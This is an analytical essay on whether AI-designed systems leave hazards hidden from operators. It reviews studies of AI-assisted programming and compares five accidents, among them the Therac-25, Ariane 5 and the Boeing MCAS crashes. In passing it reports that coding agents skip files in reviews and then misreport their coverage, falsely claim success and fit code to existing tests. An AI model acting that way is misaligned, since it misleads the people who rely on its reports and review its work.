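Even people who work with an AI throughout a task may understand the result less well than people who work without one. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial at Anthropic with 52 developers. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar Python library that lets a program do several things at once. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

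The group with AI scored 17 percentage points lower (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). Anthropic reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer most needs. The AI group was not significantly faster.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use, with average scores from 24% to 86%. People scored well if they asked for explanations or asked only about concepts, and badly if they left the work to the AI. The AI group had only 26 people, so each pattern had few users, and better programmers may have chosen better patterns.

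This trial measured how well people learned a library, not whether they understood a system they were responsible for. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing such understanding. In that study, 54 students built a small web game, either with an agent that edited the code directly or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, and then each answered 12 questions about their own code. The students with the agent built more accurate games but understood their code much less well (d > 0.80), even though they could inspect every edit before accepting it and read the agent's summary of its work. Those who accepted edits automatically tended to score worse.

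People may also be consulting documentation less. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed developers on 26 aspects of programming with and without AI. Developers reported that searching documentation or forums dropped the most with AI, and that they read documentation less and lost track more often of what their code was supposed to do. Some are probably asking an AI to read the documentation for them, which works well for questions they think to ask.

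### Which remedies anyone has tested

People who expect AI to leave fewer hazards hidden argue that AI reviewers can take over much of the reading. Bun and the company that He and colleagues studied have both tried this on a large scale, without obvious disaster. But no one measured how many hazards the AI reviewers missed in either case, and reviewers built on the same model as the designer may miss the same hazards the designer missed.

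AI reviewers also help whatever the value of c, because an agent can remove a hazard once a reviewer has found it. During the Bun translation, Claude began to write long comments to justify awkward workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject these, with the instruction to "fix the code". Similarly, if the controller won't restart the pump until the seal has cooled, the operators are safe even if they never hear about the seal. If agents could remove 40 of the 50 serious paths in the earlier example, people would need under two hours to learn about the remaining ten. But some hazards, such as the solvent's flammability, can't be removed, and each repair could introduce a new hazard.

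Another reply is that AI can write short summaries for operators. The closest test of this is the students' experience, which is discouraging, but their summaries described what the agent had just done, whereas an operator needs a page of limits and warnings. Researchers could test such a page by putting known hazards into a plant simulator, giving some operators the full record and others the summary, and counting how many hazards each group avoids. No published experiment seems to have done this. The writer of a summary also has to rank the paths to choose which ten of 5,000 to include.

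The boldest reply is that an AI could operate the system after reading the whole record, including page 9,000, and check every restart against it. This also seems untested with full design records, and agents' performance on smaller jobs gives reason for caution. The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested often skipped files in a review and then gave a misleading account of what they had covered. An AI operator would also have to recognise the relevant warning at the right moment, which is the kind of judgement that Naur thought nobody could reduce to rules.

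Human technicians would still repair the plant, and would have to take over if the AI operator failed. A technician who takes over may have only seconds to decide whether to restart a pump. She will have had less practice than today's operators, and the information about the seal may be in the AI that has failed.

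## Which causes of past accidents would worsen or ease under AI design

In five well-documented accidents involving human-designed systems, a feature worked as built but did harm that its operators did not expect. Investigators later found out why nobody had warned the operators. Comparing those reasons with the evidence on AI designers gives some idea of which ones AI would make more common.

The verdicts in this section are inferences from how AI has performed on other work. Giving an AI the original specifications and counting its mistakes would not settle the matter, because the famous accident investigations are almost certainly in current models' training data. A model that avoided the fault in Ariane 5 might be recalling it from that data. The verdicts also cover only causes already found in human designs, so they would miss any cause peculiar to AI design.

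### The Therac-25 and its missing interlocks

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that relied on a computer for most of its safety, gave six patients massive overdoses from 1985 to 1987. No official body ever investigated the accidents, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*. Leveson and Turner pieced together the standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from lawsuits and regulators' files.

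In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the letter and started the treatment. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and part of the program missed any correction made in that time. As a result, the machine fired a beam of the strength used for X-rays without the metal target that should have been in its path. The patient, who died five months later, was supposed to receive 180 rads. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times as much.

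The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), sent engineers who tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the fault. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who also died. The hospital's physicist then practised the operator's keystrokes until he could type fast enough to trigger the overdose.

The Therac-25's error was a race condition, and AI designers might well create more of these, as several models did in Improta and colleagues' tests of C code. But AI might also help find them. In the Therac-25, two parts of the program shared variables, and one part could change a variable while the other was still acting on its old value. An AI reviewer could check every shared variable for this problem. It is unclear whether AI design would lead to more or fewer timing faults overall, because nobody has measured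 whether such checks would remove more faults than AI designers add.

The same error was in the software of an earlier machine, the Therac-20, but it hurt nobody because separate protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on. At a teaching centre in Chicago, fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began using the machine. A physicist there traced this to the students' odd ways of editing the treatment settings.

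AECL decided not to duplicate all of these safeguards in the Therac-25, because the computer could monitor the machine. The older software had seemed safe partly because of separate circuits, but nobody had recorded that it depended on them because nobody knew.

AI design would probably make hidden dependence of this kind more common. Thompson's evolved circuit depended on cells that had no connection to its output, and a trained component can depend on any regularity in its examples. Software that a coding agent tests on a machine with protective circuits can come to depend on those circuits, because a dangerous command causes no harm there and the test passes. Engineers could expose the dependence by disabling the safeguards on a test rig and checking whether the software still gives safe commands, but they would have to do this for each safeguard.

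It is harder to judge whether an AI would also have removed the interlocks. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet it gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the number. An AI filling in a complete hazard table would at least have had to consider that the computer might give a wrong command. But an AI told to reduce the cost of a machine would have good reason to remove a part that the specification doesn't require, so the outcome depends on whether someone makes the interlock a requirement. Leveson observes in a later article, *The Therac-25*, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain, so the same AI could write both the main program and the software for its backup.

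AI design would more clearly help with the thin documentation. One person wrote the Therac-25 software over several years, produced very little documentation, and left AECL in 1986. The quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the Therac-25 used routines from the Therac-20. A coding agent's log would record where each routine came from, and the agent could quickly write up the reasons for its choices. Leveson and Turner recommend recording such reasons so that later engineers don't undo a safe decision by accident.

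More documentation would not have helped if it was false, though. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a small switch, although its engineers could find nothing wrong with it. AECL modified the machine and told users that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed burns a few months later, the hospital's physicist trusted that figure and did not suspect the machine. Coding agents also make false claims of success, often enough that someone has to check their logs. But human developers can make very misleading claims too, as AECL did, and no study has compared them with coding agents on this in safety work.

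### Ariane 5 and an assumption from Ariane 4

Leveson and Turner considered the Therac-25 unusual because its accidents involved coding errors. They thought most computer-related accidents came from requirements that omitted something or mishandled conditions in the outside world. The first flight of Ariane 5, a European rocket, fits that description.

On 4 June 1996, about 37 seconds after its main engine ignited, an Ariane 5 rocket lost its guidance data, swerved and broke up. That July, an inquiry board under Jacques-Louis Lions traced the failure to guidance software reused from Ariane 4. One routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. When the number became too large, the conversion failed, and the guidance unit shut down and sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data.

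Horizontal velocity built up five times faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4. If the converted number grew in proportion, it only had to reach about a fifth of the limit on the old rocket to exceed the limit on the new one:

32,767 / 5 ≈ 6,553

The designers had known that seven such conversions could fail. They protected four and left three unprotected to save processing time, because they judged that those three values would stay well within range, as they did on Ariane 4. The board did not find this reasoning in the source code, and it thought the amount of documentation had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. The project's partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the guidance units, so an engineer who read only those requirements would have had nothing to check the assumption against.

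An AI designer could make this type of accident less likely. It could write the assumption as a condition that a program checks, such as "this value stays below 32,768", and test each new trajectory against it in seconds. Nobody would have to read the documentation to find the conflict. However, Gao and Chen's recorded sessions suggest that agents don't make such comparisons by habit. AI eases this cause if someone gives it the new operating conditions, including the trajectory, and has it check the old assumptions against them.

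AI also gives engineers an alternative to reusing old code. Leveson and Turner argued that software is safe or unsafe only as part of the system it runs in, and that rewriting it completely may be safer than reusing it. Few companies had the resources to do this in 1993. Claude translated Bun's half-million lines of code in 11 days, so a team could now rewrite a guidance program for each rocket. An AI working from Ariane 5's requirements alone would probably have left out the routine that failed, because it was part of a function that did nothing useful after lift-off on that rocket.

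But old code has been tested by years of use, and a rewrite loses part of that benefit. Patel and colleagues found that agents' replacement code could pass every existing test and still handle errors differently from the original. So rewriting removes some inherited assumptions and adds new ones.

Reuse has also become much more common since 1996. Breck-McKye (2026) argues in *Software is breaking down at a systemic level* that programmers stopped knowing the details of their own systems once they could add a stranger's library with a single line. An AI could read all of those libraries and list each one's assumptions, which no human team has time to do, but it could also add libraries faster than anyone reviews the list.

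### MCAS and a number that changed late

MCAS, software that could push down the nose of a Boeing 737 MAX, contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. Boeing first designed it to act in rare high-speed manoeuvres and to move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

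The new limit of 2.5 degrees applied to each activation, and MCAS could activate again a few seconds after the pilots had countered it. Two activations without correction moved the tail 1.2 degrees under the old limit and 5 degrees under the new one. A single faulty sensor could trigger these activations, because MCAS read the wing's angle to the airflow from one sensor at a time.

Boeing did not update its safety assessment to reflect the change. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that Boeing had not given certification documents describing it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and that key certification engineers at the agency did not know about it. According to the US Justice Department, Boeing's own chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX did not know either until November 2016, when he encountered MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator.

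An AI agent could easily find every document that contains the old limit, searching the assessment, the manuals and the material for regulators within minutes of the change. The high rate of documentation drift in agents' pull requests suggests that they often don't do this without instructions, but a company could require it for every change.

Replacing 0.6 with 2.5 in each document would have made the documents consistent but still wrong. Boeing's hazard assessment assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted activation, and that assumption needed new tests because a tail that moves four times as far gives them less room for error. AI therefore eases this cause if changing a safety limit leads someone to repeat the analysis, but could worsen it if agents only keep the text consistent.

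### Knight Capital and the function nobody had used for nine years

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. An October 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes what happened.

Knight's order-routing software contained an old function called Power Peg, which split a customer's order into smaller ones and kept sending them until a running total showed the order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003. In 2005 its programmers moved the code that kept the total and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was filled.

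In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A flag is a marker in an order that determines how the software handles that order. A technician installed the new code on seven servers but missed the eighth. When orders with the flag arrived, the eighth server ran Power Peg. Knight made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders, about 19,000 per order.

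Knight's engineers thought the new code was at fault, so they removed it from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Power Peg then began to run on those servers as well.

A coding agent asked to reuse the flag would probably have searched for every use of it in the software, found Power Peg, and checked what it did. It could also search for unused functions every night. But AI models also leave unused code behind, such as the unused parameters that Improta and colleagues found, so a company would have to remove what its agents left as well as what former employees left.

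Reading the source code alone would not have prevented the accident, because the new code had already deleted Power Peg and the danger was on a server that still ran the old version. A simple program that compared the files on all eight servers would have found the difference without AI. Knight had no written procedure that required such a check. AI might ease the problem of leftover functions by making this check easy enough that firms stop skipping it, but only if the agent can inspect the running machines and not just the latest code.

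Knight also had a warning before the market opened, when its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Similarly, the Tyler operator's screen showed "Malfunction 54". The manual did not explain it, and she was used to the machine stopping for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to continue.

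Before trading began, an AI could have read all 97 emails and explained the error message. But AI systems can also flood people with false alerts. It is unclear whether AI would help with missed warnings, because that depends on whether the serious ones stand out.

### Microsoft's July fix

The most recent of the five accidents is Microsoft's email outage of 12 and 13 November 2026. In its final report, published on 20 November, Microsoft (2026) blamed a latent defect in Windows, specific to a configuration of the gateway servers through which users reach Exchange Online, its email service.

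The defect came from a fix that Microsoft began installing in July. In ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna blames "lock contention". A lock lets one processor core at a time use shared data while the others wait. On servers with many cores and heavy traffic, so much work was waiting that they stopped responding. Microsoft's load tests had mostly used weaker servers with fewer cores.

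Three ordinary conditions had to coincide. Traffic from Teams, the company's chat service, moved onto the same gateway as Exchange about 15 hours before the outage. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service. The final report attributes this to planned maintenance, while Lamanna had earlier attributed it to an unrelated issue from the day before. Then North American traffic reached its daily peak.

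A short calculation shows why more than three months without trouble proved so little. Suppose that Teams uses the shared gateway on 5% of days and that, independently, as many servers are out of service on 5% of days. (Both figures are invented.) The two then coincide on 0.25% of days, or once in 400 days on average. The chance of getting through 100 days without a coincidence is:

0.9975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

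A fault like this would therefore usually go unnoticed for its first three months. A gradual rollout also offers little protection, since Microsoft spread the July update over several weeks and observed no problems.

The age of the defect also slowed the repair. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), the company's usual tools for undoing a change did not help with one that was months old. Each server needed two restarts, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), and waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they returned. Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage*, relaying a Reuters report on internal memos, says that engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats and struggled to form a clear picture because diagnostic information was scattered across several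 systems. An AI could have helped collect this information, and Microsoft plans to use agents to do so.

Microsoft stated that AI agents played no part in the outage, which IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) also reports. That statement does not rule out that an AI tool helped write the July fix. El Cronista, summarizing the final report, makes the broader claim that Microsoft ruled out "the use of AI tools". Woodruff accepts that people wrote and reviewed the faulty code in the traditional way, and treats the outage as a baseline for what human engineering produces at its best.

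### More changes, made faster

AI designers would probably make accidents like Microsoft's more common, because they make changes cheap. If engineers make r changes a day and a fault stays dormant for d days, the number of later changes by the time it causes trouble is about:

r × d

If a fault appears 100 days after it was introduced, about 5,000 newer changes have been made at a rate of 50 a day, or 15,000 at 150 a day. Any of them could create the condition that triggers the fault, so engineers have three times as many possible triggers to rule out at the higher rate.

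AI is already increasing the number of changes by finding old flaws. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* reports that Microsoft fixed about 1,400 security flaws in one monthly update in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Each fix removes a hazard and may add another, as the July fix did. According to the memos that Business Today describes, Microsoft also wants urgent security fixes to reach its servers worldwide within an hour, whereas an earlier fix took five to six days. Faster releases protect customers from attackers but leave less time to notice faults that appear in the first few days.

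The direct evidence that faster change causes more failures is weaker than the argument for it. Woodruff cites a tracker of large cloud outages that lists 63 since 2020, with about seven a year before 2026 and 19 so far in 2026. Most began with a change, but the tracker may record recent outages more completely. He also cites Faros AI, which found 242.7% more production incidents per pull request in teams that had adopted AI heavily. Faros AI sells tools for measuring software teams, and the teams that adopted AI heavily may differ from others in other ways. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests tripled without a visible increase in reversals.

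A hazard from interacting changes could stay dormant longer than the period any of these measurements covered. The "worsens" verdict therefore rests mainly on arithmetic and on human review not having kept pace. That verdict would be wrong if companies used AI to test combinations of changes as fast as they used it to make the changes.

### Tests that left out the important condition

In all five accidents, engineers had not tested the condition under which the system failed. Microsoft tested on weaker servers, and Knight never retested Power Peg after moving its counter. Ariane 5's engineers simulated the guidance units in whole-system tests instead of using the real ones. After the crash, investigators ran the guidance software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

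Boeing tested how pilots reacted to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that these tests did not include the sensor failure that could cause such an activation, or the many alerts that would distract the crew. AECL claimed 2,700 hours of software testing for the Therac-25, but when users questioned the figure, it said this meant "2,700 hours of use".

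An AI could test far more combinations of conditions than a human team. Six kinds of server, five traffic patterns, four levels of load and four levels of missing capacity make 480 tests. A human team might run ten of these, while an agent could run all 480 if the company had the servers. Such exhaustive testing would have been a good way to find Microsoft's defect.

Testing would not have found the Therac-25's fault unless someone had thought to vary how fast the operator typed. An AI draws its list of test conditions from the specification and its general knowledge, and a model that didn't account for typing speed when designing the software may also leave it out of the tests. AI agents also sometimes build software to fit whatever tests exist. It is unclear whether AI design would worsen or ease the problem of incomplete tests. The best remedy is probably to take test conditions from the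 field, by recording how real operators type or which servers the company uses.

### When the backup has the same fault

Ariane 5 carried two guidance units so that one could take over if the other failed. Both ran the same software, and the main unit failed a fraction of a second after the backup, for the same reason. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, which a second unit guards against well. If two units each fail independently once in 1,000 flights, both will fail on the same flight about once in a million, but if a shared software fault causes the failures, both will fail together once in 1,000 flights.

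At Microsoft, the backups spread the fault. When servers stopped responding, the system automatically sent their traffic to healthy ones. If a fraction x of the servers is out of action and traffic stays constant, each remaining server carries:

1 / (1 − x) times its normal load

With 14% of servers missing, each remaining server carries about 1.16 times its normal load, and with 80% missing it carries five times. Every server had the same defect, so the extra load disabled them one after another. Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* reports Lamanna saying that more than 80% were unresponsive at the worst point, less than two hours after the failures began to spread. Barriers between parts of the gateway should have contained the problem, but a separate issue stopped them working.

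The same outage offers some evidence that a backup system with a different design helps. Lamanna said Microsoft's two gateway systems are "independent and heterogeneous", meaning that they differ in design. Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint could move to the other gateway and recovered earlier, while Exchange Online could not and stayed down longest.

AI could make shared faults more common by removing unplanned differences between products. If three companies each write their own infusion pump software, some errors will coincide, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but each team's habits will also lead to different errors. If all three companies use the same AI model, their pumps may all have the same timing error, and keeping a second brand as a backup would then give less protection than hospital staff expect.

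This is an inference, because nobody has compared how often such products fail together before and after their makers adopted AI. But it fits the evidence that models share blind spots, even across companies. AI would worsen this cause unless the backup works on a different principle. The Therac-20's protective circuits did, so no software error could disable them.

### Information that owners keep back

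Boeing had known about MCAS for years before the crashes, but airline pilots had not heard of it. The company wanted regulators to let pilots of the previous 737 fly the new one without simulator training. According to the US House transportation committee, Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if that training was required. In 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed.

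AECL also told its customers less than it knew. After the first Tyler accident, the hospital's physicist asked whether other patients had suffered overdoses. He says AECL told him it knew of none, although the Hamilton accident had happened eight months earlier. AECL later refused to give users the source code. At Chernobyl, secrecy had political motives. Soviet officials did not tell the operators about a control rod hazard that some specialists knew about.

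Better records would not have changed these decisions, because someone at each organisation already had the information. If an AI designed the system, the company that owns the design would still decide what goes into the manual. Regulators' access to design records therefore matters more than whether a human or an AI does the designing. A regulator with a legal right to inspect the full record could learn more from an AI's logs than from AECL's sparse files.

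AI may give companies one more thing to conceal. Hanna and Muldowney argue in *Why is Everything Breaking?* that outsiders would be unlikely to learn if AI-written code caused an outage, because companies want to defend their investments in AI and avoid rehiring programmers. They have no evidence that Microsoft concealed such an outage, and think neglected maintenance and the loss of experienced staff are more likely causes of the recent outages. Woodruff concedes that nobody can name an outage caused by AI-written code, but Hanna and Muldowney's argument is another reason not to treat that as evidence that the code is safe.

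### The verdicts

The table lists each cause and whether AI design would probably ease or worsen it, compared with design by the human teams in these accidents. Each verdict depends on the condition in the last column.

| Cause | Accident | Direction under AI design | Condition on which it depends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated or forgotten assumption | Ariane 5 | Eases | The AI receives the new operating conditions and checks old assumptions against them. |
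| Leftover function | Knight Capital, Ariane 5 | Eases | The AI can inspect what is running on every machine, not just the latest code. |
| Document not updated after a change | MCAS | Eases | A changed safety limit leads to a new analysis, not just a new number in the text. |
| Thin documentation | Therac-25 | Eases | The company requires a record, and someone checks it against the logs. |
| False assurance that a fault is fixed | Therac-25 | Unclear | Someone other than the designer tests the repair. |
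| Timing fault | Therac-25 | Unclear | Searches for race conditions remove more of them than AI designers add. |
| Missing hardware safeguard | Therac-25 | Unclear | The specification requires the safeguard. |
| Warning unread or not understood | Therac-25, Knight Capital | Unclear | Serious warnings stand out from false ones. |
| Tests that left out an important condition | All five | Unclear | Testers take conditions from real use as well as from the specification. |
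| Interactions among many fast changes | Microsoft | Worsens | Testing of combinations does not keep pace with the number of changes. |
| Same fault in the backup or in other products | Ariane 5, Microsoft | Worsens | The backup comes from the same model or works on the same principle. |
| Dependence on effects outside the specification | Therac-25 | Worsens | Engineers do not test parts with their safeguards disabled and under unusual conditions. |
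| Information withheld for commercial or political reasons | MCAS, Therac-25 | Little change | The owner still decides what operators and regulators learn. |
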